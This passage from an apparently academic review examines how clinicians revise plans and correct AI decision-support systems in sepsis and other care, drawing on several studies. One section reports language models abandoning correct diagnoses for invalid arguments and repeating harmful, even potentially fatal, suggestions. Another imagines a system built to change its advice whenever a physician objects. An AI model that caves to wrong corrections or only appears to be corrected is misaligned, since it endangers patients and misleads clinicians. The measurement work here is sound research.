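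Researchers could measure both rates by removing a needed action from some of the advice and counting how often clinicians added it back, with and without an explanation. The physician study by Wu and colleagues comes closest. It recorded which of the AI's suggestions physicians left out and which appropriate actions they added, but it did not compare results with and without explanations.

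## Whether clinicians change the plan when the evidence changes

A plan that contains everything the patient needs on Monday can be wrong by Wednesday. Plan revisability covers whether the clinician changes a plan that has become wrong and keeps one that is still sound.

Reversibility is a property of the treatment, while revisability concerns what the clinician does after starting it. A nurse can stop a drip in seconds, but a surgeon cannot undo an amputation, and many treatments fall between the two. A physician can cancel the next dose of gentamicin, for example, but the damage the drug sometimes does to hearing and balance may be permanent. A clinician can therefore revise a plan promptly and still be too late, or leave a drip running for days after the patient has stopped needing it. Reversibility also affects how sure a physician should be before starting a treatment.

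Revisability also differs from inconsistency. A physician who switches antibiotics every morning without new information is inconsistent, because the changes are not a response to the patient's condition.

### What an explanation has to contain

An explanation that supports revision has to give the assumptions behind the advice, the findings that would overturn it and the time to look for them. Suppose the physician in the invented sepsis case has rejected gentamicin and ordered ceftriaxone, an antibiotic that seldom harms the kidneys, along with fluid and cultures. A useful explanation of that plan might include the following:

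| Assumption | Finding that would overturn it | When to check |
|---|---|---|
| Ceftriaxone kills the bacteria causing the infection | A culture grows bacteria that resist it | When the laboratory reports, usually on day two or three |
| Nothing is blocking the flow of urine | A scan shows a blocked kidney | At once if the patient gets worse, otherwise if there is no improvement by day three |
| The patient can tolerate more fluid | Breathing gets harder or oxygen levels fall | After each half-litre |

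On day two, the laboratory reports that the bacteria are resistant to ceftriaxone. The patient's blood pressure and lactate have improved, probably because of the fluid, but a busy physician might think the antibiotic is working. In a patient this ill, the physician should usually still switch to a drug that kills the bacteria. The table makes the switch easier because it lists the culture result as the way to judge the antibiotic.

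The system's original explanation, which cited low blood pressure and raised lactate, would not help the physician here. Neither reading depends on which bacteria are present, so the culture result could not contradict the explanation. Because both readings have improved, the explanation might even encourage the physician to continue the wrong drug.

Physicians already review cultures routinely, so the extra benefit in this case could be small. A list of findings to watch for may also draw attention away from findings not on it, such as a rash from the new drug. The studies below are relevant to parts of this proposal, but none compared advice with and without such a list.

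### Measuring revision

Researchers often measure how far people move towards advice with the weight on advice (also called the weight of advice), and Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues list several studies that did. A physician who plans to give 500 ml of fluid, receives advice to give 1,500 ml and orders 800 ml scores 0.3, because the order moved 300 ml of the 1,000 ml towards the advice. As with the drug dose in the earlier example, the score does not show whether the change was right. The extra 300 ml might be too much for a patient with a failing heart and far too little for a dehydrated one. The measure also handles only one quantity at a time and is undefined when the advice matches the original plan.

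Advice is also not new evidence about the patient. The physicians in the Imperial simulation changed 46% of their prescriptions after seeing the AI's recommendation, although the patients' conditions had not changed. One study in the review by Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues at least separated changes that led to right decisions from those that led to wrong ones.

A better measure compares how often clinicians revise a plan when they should with how often they revise it when they should not:

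evidence-sensitive revision = share of plans revised when evidence counts against them − share revised when it does not

A physician who never changes a plan scores 0, and so does one who always changes it. In an invented trial, half the patients have bacteria that resist the first antibiotic and half have bacteria that it kills. Physicians work without an explanation or with one of two kinds:

| | Changed drug when bacteria were resistant | Changed drug when it was working | Difference |
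|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 70% | 10% | 60 points |
| Explanation stressing that the advice is uncertain | 85% | 25% | 60 points |
| Explanation naming the culture as the deciding test | 85% | 5% | 80 points |

Both explanations make physicians more likely to change a drug when there is resistance to it, but the first also makes them abandon drugs that were working. If a study counted only necessary changes, the two explanations would score equally.

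The difference between the two rates treats a missed change and a needless one as equally bad, but leaving a patient with sepsis on a drug that does not work is usually worse than swapping one effective drug for another. Researchers should therefore report both rates and, if they combine them, weight each by the severity of the error. They also need to check what the physician changed to, since replacing one ineffective antibiotic with another counts as a revision but does not help the patient.

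Time to revision is the time between the evidence becoming available and the clinician changing the order. Averaging it over only the clinicians who changed the order can mislead. If 20 of 100 physicians switch within two hours and the other 80 never do, the average is under two hours. Reporting the share of all clinicians who switched by a set deadline, such as six hours after the laboratory report, avoids this problem.

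### How much a test result should change a physician's mind

Sometimes researchers can calculate how large a revision should be. Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) did this with 372 Danish primary care physicians in *AI adoption by human experts*, a discussion paper that has not been peer-reviewed. The physicians read six written cases of possible urinary tract infection. For each case, they estimated the probability of infection and decided whether to prescribe an antibiotic, then saw a positive or negative result and answered again.

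The researchers randomly told physicians that the result came from a urine dipstick, a familiar test, or from an AI tool that used the patient's records. In both groups they described the result as having a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%. It would thus be positive for 80% of infected patients and negative for 60% of uninfected ones. Bayes' rule gives the correct new probability:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

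The likelihood ratio is 0.8 ÷ 0.4 = 2 for a positive result and 0.2 ÷ 0.6 = 1/3 for a negative one. A physician who starts at a probability of 50% should go up to 67% after a positive result and down to 25% after a negative one, so the negative result should change the estimate more.

Physicians changed their estimates by an average of 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result and about 11 points after an identical result from the AI. Around a third of the AI group barely responded to the results in most cases, compared with 7% of the dipstick group. Physicians gave about the right weight to positive AI results but too little to negative ones, so they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

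In a second part of the experiment, physicians saw a dipstick result and an AI result that agreed. The researchers told some of them that the AI had already taken the dipstick into account, so the dipstick added little or nothing. These physicians still changed their estimates almost as much as those who believed the two results were independent. An explanation that lists a blood result the physician has already considered could lead to the same double counting, because the physician may treat the AI's advice as new support for a result that the advice was based on.

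Huang and colleagues suggest that designers could avoid this by hiding the individual results behind a recommendation, though they recognise that this conflicts with efforts to explain AI. They also suggest building tools that supply only information the physician lacks. For treatment, hiding the inputs seems risky, since the physician with the gentamicin advice needs to know whether it takes the kidneys into account. An explanation could instead mark which inputs the physician has already seen. The experiment used a hypothetical tool and did not test such marking, but it shows how to judge whether physicians change their minds by the right amount.

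### Sepsis advice that is worse in complex cases

In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) studied how intensive-care physicians respond to advice that is often wrong. Their system compares a patient with 100 similar patients from past hospital records. It groups those patients by the fluids and vasopressors they received over the next four hours, and recommends the treatment given to the group with the lowest death rate.

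The researchers first tested the system on the records of 6,928 patients it had not seen in training. The difficulty with such a test is that the records show only what happened under the treatment the clinicians chose. The researchers used weighted importance sampling, which gives more weight to patients whose actual treatment matched the AI's recommendations. For each four-hour step in a patient's stay:

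weight = product, over all steps so far, of (chance that the AI would choose the treatment given ÷ chance that clinicians would choose it)

estimated value of the AI's advice = sum of (weight × later reward) ÷ sum of weights

The reward is +15 if the patient survives and −15 if the patient dies, with small adjustments before then for changes in organ failure. The method assumes that the AI nearly always chooses its recommended treatment and is equally likely to choose any of the other eleven the rest of the time. If the recommended treatment gets a 90% chance, each of the others gets about 0.9%. A single clinician decision that differs from the recommendation then cuts the patient's weight to 1/99 of what it would have been had the clinician followed it, if clinicians were equally likely to choose either treatment.

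Overall, the AI's advice had a higher estimated value than the clinicians' decisions, but not in several kinds of complex case.

| Patients | AI's estimated value minus clinicians' (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| All | +2.97 (1.22 to 4.61) |
| Plausible treatments very different from one another | −1.43 (−4.21 to 1.83) |
| Abnormal results in many organ systems | −2.98 (−6.24 to 1.38) |
| Many plausible treatments | −1.70 (−4.97 to 3.72) |
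| Severe organ failure | +2.37 (−1.28 to 5.37) |

The AI's advantage over the clinicians was significantly smaller for the first two kinds of complex case in the table than for other patients, although none of these subgroup results shows on its own that the AI was worse. Severe illness alone made no clear difference, which suggests that the problem was conflicting information and not simply how sick the patients were.

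These estimates need caution because they depend heavily on relatively few patients. The AI and the clinicians agreed on fluids 67.6% of the time. If agreement at each step were independent, only about 2% of patients would match for ten steps in a row, or 40 hours of care. The true share may be higher because agreement probably runs in streaks. The researchers capped the largest 0.1% of weights to limit the influence of these few patients, which makes the estimates steadier but can also bias them.

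The method also cannot correct for reasons that clinicians did not record. Suppose a doctor stops fluids because the patient looks better. If the patient survives, the records make stopping fluids look beneficial. The recommendations could contain the same error, since they are based on death rates among patients whose doctors chose their treatment. Finally, the method estimates what would happen if clinicians always followed the AI, but sometimes they do not follow it.

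### How physicians used the advice

The second part of the study therefore tested 228 critical care physicians in the United States. The researchers wrote six complex cases based on real patients, and each physician chose a treatment for four to six of them. Each case offered 14 to 16 choices. Five sepsis specialists who had not seen the AI's advice had rated every choice from 1 to 7, and the researchers called the highest-rated choices for each patient optimal.

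Each physician worked on one case without AI and the rest with AI advice. Some saw a single recommended treatment, some saw two or three options to consider, and others saw one to three options to avoid.

| Form of advice | Optimal choices | Optimal choices if physicians had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | – |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
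| Options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians shown a single recommendation chose optimally 56.3% of the time, compared with 31.8% if they had always followed it. They would also have beaten 31.8% by ignoring the advice, since physicians working unaided chose optimally 47.1% of the time. The more useful comparison is with this unaided rate, and that difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Neither of the other formats differed significantly from unaided work.

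A single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than advice on which options to avoid. It may also have been better than no advice. One secondary analysis, which accepted good treatments as well as the best ones and adjusted for the quality of the advice, showed a significant benefit over no advice. The originally planned analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, showed a smaller, uncertain benefit.

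Physicians who saw options to consider moved towards them about as much when the options were poor as when they were good. One might reasonably expect options to protect better against bad advice than a single instruction does, because they seem to leave the physician more room to think. When the AI wrongly listed a good treatment among the options to avoid, physicians chose that treatment 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without AI. Some physicians found conflicting options frustrating, and Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that a simple recommendation left them more attention for the patient.

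### Adapting the advice

The researchers propose that physicians overcame weak recommendations through "advice adaptation", in which a physician sees a surprising recommendation, reconsiders the patient and moves part of the way towards the advice. To look for this, the researchers arranged the treatments on a grid, with fluids on one axis and vasopressors on the other, and counted how often physicians chose the recommended treatment or one next to it.

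Physicians chose a neighbouring treatment 38.8% of the time when the recommendation was poor, compared with 25.5% without AI, and 21.3% of the time when it was good, compared with 48.7% without AI. A study that recorded only whether physicians followed the advice would have missed both differences. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (2023), an earlier study of sepsis advice, similarly found that clinicians most often adopted part of a recommendation, such as the fluids but not the vasopressors.

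Adaptation did not always protect against poor recommendations. Physicians chose the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, up from 8.0% without AI, and the increase was not clearly smaller when the recommendation was poor. Choosing a neighbouring treatment could help in these cases because the best treatment was often next to the poor recommendation on the grid, but a small adjustment would not help if the best treatment were on the other side. The researchers added this analysis after collecting the data, and it covers only six cases, so advice adaptation is a plausible explanation that still needs a direct test.

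In one case, a 63-year-old woman with sepsis from a kidney infection had very low blood pressure, but faint crackles in her lungs suggested that more fluid might be risky. Physicians who saw a single AI recommendation were 24 percentage points more likely than unaided physicians to choose a conditional plan, in which they would give some fluid and start a vasopressor only if she did not respond. The AI could not recommend such a plan because its list of treatments contained no conditional ones, so the physicians themselves had added the finding that would make them change course.

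The study does not show that explanations encourage clinicians to change the plan when the evidence changes. It varied the form of the advice, and the single recommendation always came with the same brief reason, that similar patients who received the treatment had the lowest risk of death. Of the 158 physicians who wrote comments, 23 asked for a causal explanation. Their request is sensible because patients taken off fluids might have low mortality only because doctors stop fluids when patients are recovering. A physician who knew this would have a reason to check whether their own patient was recovering too.

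### When patients' recoveries contradict the AI

Physicians in another set of experiments did much less to correct the AI. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) reports results from 223 self-described physicians recruited through an online survey platform. Each physician treated 60 imaginary patients with an invented disease. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and half as less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to give each patient the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

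In the first experiment, 70% of patients in both label groups recovered with the drug and 20% without it, so the drug's true effectiveness was 50 on the researchers' scale from 0 to 100. In the second, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so its true effectiveness was 0.

| | Labelled highly sensitive | Labelled less sensitive |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment: patients given the drug | 89% | 56% |
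| First experiment: judged effectiveness (true value 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Second experiment: patients given the drug | 78% | 37% |
| Second experiment: judged effectiveness (true value 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The physicians saw the evidence against the labels but continued to believe them. Their own decisions made this evidence harder to interpret. In the first experiment, they gave the drug to about 27 of the 30 patients labeled "highly sensitive" and 17 of the 30 other patients. On average, about 19 patients in the first group and 14 in the second would recover. The labels would appear to be right, although the difference came entirely from how many patients received the drug. To discover the error, a physician had to compare recovery rates among treated patients alone.

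In the second experiment, the AI's labels probably do not fully explain why physicians believed that a useless drug worked. Physicians rated the drug 47.2 out of 100 even for patients whom the AI had labelled less sensitive. People often credit a treatment when most patients would recover anyway, and the experiment had no group without AI labels. The effect of the labels is closer to the gap of about 20 points between the two labelled groups.

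Vinas and colleagues acknowledge that trusting the labels may have been reasonable at first. The physicians knew nothing about the disease, the drug or the AI's error rate, and medicine trains them to follow established classifications. But these reasons do not explain why they still judged the drug so differently for the two groups after seeing 60 outcomes. The study averaged treatment decisions over the whole session and asked for judgements only at the end, so it does not show whether some physicians had begun to revise their views. The labels were also never right, so nobody can calculate an evidence-sensitive revision rate from these experiments.

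Unlike these participants, the sepsis physicians knew the disease and could compare the recommendation with blood pressure, lung findings and their own experience. Physicians can adapt questionable advice when they have independent grounds for judging it, but they may need help seeing the main evidence when it is a pattern across many patients. An explanation could have included instructions for the participants to compare the recovery rates of treated patients with different labels, and to stop trusting the labels if the rates were the same.

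The Danish physicians, by contrast, gave an AI result too little weight. They had made their own estimates first and knew how often the tool was wrong. The participants in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* saw the AI's label before deciding and received no error rate. These differences could explain the opposite results, though the tasks differed in many other ways. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* provides some support for the role of error rates. In its three experiments with a simulated diagnostic task, warnings reduced the bias people picked up from a faulty AI.

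### What makes physicians think again

Sivaraman, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, examined which pieces of information lead clinicians to reconsider a decision. They observed six intensive-care teams, then asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while treating four complex sepsis cases. Each physician had AI help on three of the cases, with a different display each time. The displays showed information such as predicted risks, recommended treatments and what other clinicians had done for similar patients.

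Physicians paid attention to unusual features of a patient. One display highlighted a history of heart valve disease in a woman with low blood pressure. Valve disease can make extra fluid dangerous, but a recent scan showed no current valve problem. Four of the five physicians who saw the display looked for further evidence about her heart and concluded that she could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians who treated her without AI gave more than a litre of fluid.

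The researchers observed no influence from the features that made a patient typical. Physicians may have little reason to reconsider when an explanation shows that the patient resembles many others.

In four cases, physicians also rejected or reconsidered a plan after seeing that few clinicians had chosen it for similar patients. One was about to stop fluids and give diuretics, drugs that remove excess fluid, until the display showed that "pretty much nobody did that". This information could help a physician catch a mistake, but it could also lead them to abandon a good plan for an unusual patient. Other doctors' choices are weaker evidence than a culture result because they reveal nothing new about the patient being treated.

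Surprising recommendations sometimes led physicians to ask better questions. In one case, the AI recommended neither fluids nor vasopressors for a patient on a ventilator. The physician disagreed but wondered why the AI had recommended this, and realised that a sedative might be lowering the patient's blood pressure. The physician decided to give some fluid and stop treatment if the patient improved. The AI had not mentioned the sedative, so the physician came up with the explanation, the new plan and the condition for changing it.

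These observations can help researchers choose what to test, but they don't show which information improves treatment. The researchers did not score the decisions, each display combined several kinds of information, and only five or six physicians saw each display for a given case. The physicians also reconsidered cases in which the patient's condition stayed the same. This is a step towards plan revisability, but on a ward they would also have to notice when the patient had changed.

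The intensive-care teams said that when they were unsure, they often gave a small treatment and watched what happened. One clinician said that "response to treatment is diagnostic information". For example, a physician might give 250 ml of fluid to see whether blood pressure rises before giving more. An explanation could help by including what response to expect and how soon, so that the physician can recognise when the treatment hasn't worked and doesn't simply repeat the dose.

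When a system shows its explanation also matters. One physician in the think-aloud study wanted to treat a patient with an unusually slow heart rate in the normal way first, and to think harder about the heart rate only if that failed. Most systems show their explanation along with the advice, which would be too early for this physician. For the patient with resistant bacteria, it would be most useful to show the assumption about the antibiotic again when the laboratory result arrives on day two.

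## Whether clinicians can correct the system

When a physician changes a plan to correct an AI system's bad advice, the system itself does not change and may repeat the advice an hour later. System correctability concerns whether the system changes its advice in response to valid corrections but not invalid ones.

Suppose the system in the invented sepsis case does read kidney results but used one from three months ago, when the patient's kidneys were healthy. This morning's blood test shows that they are failing. The physician can override the recommendation by ordering another antibiotic. That protects the patient for now, but the system still uses the old result and may recommend gentamicin again to the doctor on the night shift.

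The physician can also correct the case by entering this morning's result or by objecting that a three-month-old test cannot justify a full dose. If the system then changes its advice, everyone treating this patient benefits, but the next patient with an outdated result will still get the same bad advice.

To prevent that, someone has to correct the model, which changes the advice for later patients. One example is the control suggested earlier, which blocks gentamicin until the system has a recent kidney result. This kind of correction can prevent the most errors but also cause the most, because a badly chosen rule could delay antibiotics for every patient still waiting for a blood test.

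### Correcting a model through its explanation

The idea that explanations should make correction possible came from outside medicine. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) described a system that explains each prediction and lets the user correct it by editing the explanation. The prototype sorted messages into hockey and baseball folders. It listed the words it relied on, with bars showing how strongly each word pointed to each topic. Users could add or remove words and drag the bars up or down.

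The edits worked because the bars were part of the calculation:

chance of a word in a topic = (times the word appears in the topic's messages + user's adjustment) ÷ (the same sum for all words)

Raising the hockey bar for "goalie" had the same effect as showing the system hockey messages in which the word was more common.

Kulesza and colleagues gave 77 people with little or no programming experience 30 minutes to improve a sorter that had learned from only ten messages. Forty had the explanations, and the other 37 could only label messages with the right topic. The explanation group's sorters reached an average F1 score of 0.85, compared with 0.77 for the labelling group, and each of the explanation group's actions improved the score about twice as much. But when the researchers recalculated the scores using every word in the labelled messages, the labelling group, which had labelled almost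 four times as many messages, scored 0.94 and the explanation group 0.87.

Editing explanations therefore helped most when examples were scarce, which is encouraging for medicine, where a particular dangerous error may occur only a few times a year. Kulesza and colleagues' design principle of always honouring the user's feedback is harder to transfer to medicine. Users decide what belongs in their own email folders, but a physician can be wrong about whether a patient's kidneys are failing. Their advice to make every correction reversible suits medicine much better.

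*Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018) addresses models that give the right answer for the wrong reason. Its method, CAIPI, shows the user an example with the model's prediction and explanation, and the user marks any features that should not have mattered. CAIPI then generates copies of the example in which those features vary but the label stays the same, and trains the model on them. For instance, a radiologist could mark the eyeball in a brain scan as irrelevant, and the model would learn from copies with that region altered.

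Later work extended the idea to other kinds of explanation. *A Comprehensive Taxonomy for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) mentions a medical system, LearnWithME, in which users correct written explanations by adding constraints. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) surveyed the field in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning*, covering ways to build new models and to edit and debug existing ones.

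### Where the correction loop breaks

A correction made through an explanation has to pass through several steps:

1. The system shows its advice and an explanation.
2. The clinician notices an error and works out its cause.
3. The clinician enters a correction in a form the system can use.
4. The system changes whatever produced the error, or rejects the correction.
5. The system recalculates its advice, and the clinician checks the result.

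In the sepsis case, the loop breaks at the second step if the explanation shows that kidney function was normal but omits the date of the test. With the date, the physician could see the problem at once. The loop breaks at the third step if the screen lets the physician reject the advice but not enter a new result, because the hospital then learns that the physician disagreed but not why.

An unfaithful explanation is a more serious problem, because the clinician may correct a reason the model never used. Suppose again that the system does not use kidney function to set the dose, and that a language model with no access to the system's workings writes the explanation. The explanation says the dose is suitable because kidney function is normal. When the physician corrects this, the language model rewrites the text to mention the failing kidneys, but the dose stays the same because it never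 depended on kidney function.

The physician can at least see that this correction failed. It would be worse if the developers had made the system lower the dose whenever a physician objected. The new advice would suit this patient, and the physician would reasonably believe that the system now took kidney function into account. But the system would still recommend the full dose for the next patient with failing kidneys.

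A model is also harder to correct when its explanation only approximates it. Some methods explain a complex model by fitting a much simpler one to its behaviour around a single case. A user can easily edit the simple model, but *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) points out that someone then has to translate the edit back into the original. Reducing the weight of age in a five-line summary does not determine which of the original model's parameters should change. The message sorter avoided this problem because its model was simple enough for users to edit directly.

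Before clinicians use the system, developers can test whether correcting an input changes its advice. For example, they can change the kidney value and run the system again. If the recommended dose stays the same however poor the kidney function is, the developers have found a fault in the model, and the interface should not invite physicians to correct that value.

### Contestability, justification and recourse

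Researchers often call a system contestable if people can challenge its decisions. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, define contestability more narrowly, as giving people information they can use as grounds for demanding that an institution revoke a decision about them. They count reviewing, correcting or rerunning a decision as forms of revocation.

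They separate contesting a decision from justification, which concerns whether an institution should use the model, and from recourse, which helps people get a better decision in future. If a system advised against an operation because a patient smoked, telling the patient to stop smoking and return in six months would be recourse. A patient who stopped years ago could instead contest the decision by showing that the record was out of date. Evidence that the system's advice is reliable across many patients would be relevant only to justification.

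Counterfactual explanations suit recourse better than contestation. In an example from Huang and Grote, a bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its record of her finances is wrong. If the bank tells her that she would have qualified with a debt-to-income ratio below a certain figure, she may realise that hers is already lower. But many counterfactuals are true of the same decision, and one about a different factor would not reveal the mistake. They conclude that the bank would do better to check the record with her directly.

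The outdated kidney result is the same kind of error. A counterfactual showing that poor kidney function would have led to a smaller dose would alert the physician, but one about blood pressure would not. Showing the result with its date takes less work than generating either counterfactual and is more reliable.

For errors that are harder to find, Huang and Grote propose letting people test a limited number of their own counterfactuals, with help from a case worker who knows the system. A physician could ask what the system would recommend if the kidneys were failing. If it still recommended the full dose, the fault would be in the model, and entering the new result would not change the recommendation.

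Huang and Grote's account deals with fully automated decisions about laypeople, whose interests may conflict with the institution's. A physician has more expertise and can override the advice, but may have only a minute to find the fault. Patients are more like the laypeople in that account. Ploug and Holm (2025), in *The Limits of Explainability in Health AI*, list questions that patients could reasonably ask, including where the system gets its information about them, and argue that current explanation methods do not adequately answer many of these questions. A patient who learned that the system had used a three-month-old blood test might be the first to mention a newer test from that morning.

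### Explanations in the form of arguments

Argument-based explanations give reasons for and against each option, so a user can dispute one reason without rejecting the rest. *Argumentative Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) contrasts this approach, in which people inspect and revise the reasoning itself, with conventional XAI, which explains a finished decision. *Contestability in Quantitative Argumentation* (2025) notes that people can also use such explanations to correct bad reasoning behind a correct output. For example, a system might recommend the right dose only because two errors in the patient's record cancelled out, and a physician who looked only at the dose would miss both.

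*Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* (Dejl, Williams and Toni, 2026) describes ArgEval, a system of this kind for choosing treatments for glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. A language model reads the clinical guidelines, lists the treatment options and writes general arguments for and against each one. Each argument has a starting strength between 0 and 1 and a condition that determines which patients it applies to. For each patient, the system drops the arguments that do not apply and calculates how well the rest support each treatment.

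When several arguments are on the same side, the system first combines them:

combined strength = 1 − product of (1 − strength of each argument)

It then adjusts the treatment's starting score:

if the case for it is stronger: score = start + (1 − start) × (for − against)

if the case against it is stronger: score = start − start × (against − for)

In a similar system for sepsis, full-dose gentamicin might start at 0.5. An argument for it, that gentamicin kills the likely bacteria, has a strength of 0.6. An argument against it, that the drug can injure failing kidneys, has a strength of 0.8 and applies only if a blood test shows poor kidney function.

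with the old result: 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.80

with this morning's result: 0.5 − 0.5 × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.40

The physician corrects the case by entering the new result, which makes the argument about the kidneys apply. The physician might also discover that a result of any age meets the condition, and change the condition to require a recent one. That would correct the model, because the system uses the same general arguments for every patient. Dejl and colleagues call these two abilities local and global contestability. In their case study, corrections prompted by a single case substantially improved the system's performance. But the researchers made those corrections themselves, and a physician who knew the system less well could just as easily spread a mistake to other patients' cases.

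These explanations are faithful in that the system calculates its score from the arguments and strengths it displays. But a language model chose those strengths, and the explanations do not justify them. If the argument about the kidneys had a strength of 0.5 instead of 0.8, gentamicin would score 0.55 even with this morning's result. A physician would need to know where the 0.8 came from before deciding whether to change it.

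*A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (Liedeker, Sanchez-Graillet and colleagues, 2025) tested simpler arguments with eight physicians from two epilepsy departments. The physicians read ten real cases of people who had briefly lost consciousness, diagnosed each one, and rated three arguments for the AI's diagnosis on five-point scales. One argument gave two features that supported the diagnosis. Another described changes that would have led to a different diagnosis, and the third gave reasons for ruling out the alternatives.

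The physicians found the argument from supporting features the easiest to understand and the most plausible. They considered none of the three arguments very complete, and most would not have used any of them to explain the case to a colleague, partly because they had no information about how reliable the predictions and explanations were. They often ruled out alternatives in their own explanations, but gave low ratings to the AI's arguments that did the same.

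Liedeker and colleagues did not ask the physicians to correct the system, and the physicians hardly needed its help, since in eight of the ten cases all eight made the right diagnosis. Correction would also have been harder because of how the researchers wrote the supporting arguments. When the model's most influential features were not on the specialists' list of relevant ones, the researchers substituted less influential features from the list. This made the argument look more sensible, but it hid the cases in which the model had relied on something it should have ignored.

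*CHORAL* (Koh, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that uses data on activities such as sleep and movement to predict how a mental health patient's condition may develop between visits. The software assesses depression, anxiety, stress and sleep separately before combining the results, and keeps the disagreements and revisions for the clinician to inspect. Twenty-two clinicians rated it higher than a simpler version for giving them grounds to challenge its judgements. The ratings do not show whether the clinicians would have objected to the predictions that were wrong, or how the system would have responded if they had.

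### When the clinician is wrong

Räz, Pahud De Mortanges and Reyes (2025), in *Explainable AI in medicine*, imagine a radiologist questioning and challenging a system's diagnosis in conversation. Physicians can already argue with a language model, but many models change their answers whether or not the argument is right.

*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 configurations of eight language models on 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each model listed possible diagnoses and next steps from the case description alone, and again with notes from a simulated clinician. The expert notes came from the published discussion and included the correct diagnosis. For the misleading notes, the researchers removed that diagnosis and substituted next steps that an inexperienced doctor might suggest. The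 instructions told the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

With the expert notes, the correct diagnosis appeared on the models' lists an average of 20.4 percentage points more often. Some of this gain probably came from copying, since the notes contained the answer. The misleading notes lowered this rate by an average of 5.4 points, and by 29.8 points for GPT-4o.

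The models also repeated dangerous suggestions. Clinicians had rated the harm that each of 246 misleading next steps could cause. Over 20 runs per case, the average model repeated 58% of the mildly harmful steps at least once, and 32% of those that could cause death. Keeping only the suggestions that appeared in more than half of the runs reduced the share of potentially fatal steps repeated to 5%, but also removed about a fifth of the helpful steps that experts had suggested.

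In another experiment, the researchers challenged each model's leading diagnosis. They argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong and for a plausible alternative if it was right.

| Model | Changed to the correct diagnosis after a valid argument | Changed to a wrong diagnosis after an invalid argument | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100.0% | 97.0% | 3.0 points |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 99.6% | 0.4 points |
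| GPT-5 without reasoning mode | 86.4% | 45.7% | 40.7 points |
| GPT-5 with reasoning mode | 26–28% | 6–7% | about 20 points |
| Qwen3 80B Thinking | 11.9% | 6.6% | 5.3 points |

GPT-4o and Llama accepted invalid arguments almost as often as valid ones, so a physician could learn almost nothing from their agreement. They would still look perfect if judged only on ease of revision. Qwen3 Thinking had the opposite fault and rarely changed its answer for any reason.

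The choice between the two versions of GPT-5 depends on how often the physician is right. If v is the share of arguments that are valid, the share of disputes that end with the correct diagnosis is:

without reasoning mode: 0.864v + 0.543(1 − v)

with reasoning mode: about 0.263v + 0.938(1 − v)

The version without reasoning mode does better once v exceeds about 40%. The comparison is rough because the valid and invalid arguments concerned different cases. It also treats the model's answer as final, although a physician can override a system that keeps a wrong answer after a valid correction. If the system instead changes a right answer to match the physician's wrong one, the physician gets no warning. Rejecting valid corrections may therefore harm patients less than the calculation suggests, provided that physicians are confident enough to overrule the system.

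Requiring physicians to give reasons for their corrections would not reliably solve the problem. GPT-5 without reasoning mode abandoned a correct diagnosis in 16.5% of cases when given an invalid argument without supporting reasons, and in 45.7% when the argument included them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, adding supporting reasons lowered the share from 73.9% to 42.9%.

Admitting uncertainty was more useful. In tests with three models, stating that the clinician was not confident restored most of the accuracy lost to misleading notes and preserved the benefit of expert ones. The models also repeated mildly and moderately harmful suggestions much less consistently, though the effect on the most dangerous suggestions was less reliable. A physician who objects to a dose could therefore tell the system whether the objection is based on a new blood result or only on a suspicion.

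The experiments used short, polished arguments about diagnoses and further tests, and the models date from 2024 and 2025, so the percentages should not be applied to a current system that recommends treatment. The results still give developers good reason to test every such system with invalid corrections as well as valid ones.

### Measuring correctability

Lopez and colleagues call the acceptance of valid arguments "corrigibility" and resistance to invalid ones "resilience". For treatment advice, the equivalent rates are:

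uptake of valid corrections = valid corrections accepted ÷ valid corrections offered

uptake of invalid corrections = invalid corrections accepted ÷ invalid corrections offered

discrimination = uptake of valid corrections − uptake of invalid corrections

A correction counts as accepted only if the system's advice changes accordingly. A chatbot that apologises to the physician but still recommends the same dose has not accepted the correction.

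In an invented test, a system accepts 45 of 50 valid corrections and 30 of 50 invalid ones:

discrimination = 90% − 60% = 30 points

A developer who reported only the 90% could call the system highly correctable, although it also accepts most invalid corrections. A second system that accepted 40% of valid corrections and 10% of invalid ones would have the same discrimination but behave very differently on a ward. If 90 of every 100 real corrections were valid, the first system would make 81 good changes and 6 bad ones, while the second would make 36 good changes and 1 bad one. The first would be better unless accepting a bad correction was more than nine times as harmful as refusing a good one. Researchers therefore need to report the acceptance rates for both valid and invalid corrections, as with revisions of a plan.

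Evaluating a correction to the model also requires counting the unwanted changes it causes elsewhere. After tightening its rule on old kidney results, the hospital could rerun the system on the records of 500 past patients, 40 of whom had outdated results that should now change the advice. If the advice changed for 38 of those patients and for 23 of the other 460, the correction would have worked in 95% of the cases it was meant for and caused possibly unwanted changes in 5% of the rest. Specialists would have to examine those 23 changes, since some might be improvements.

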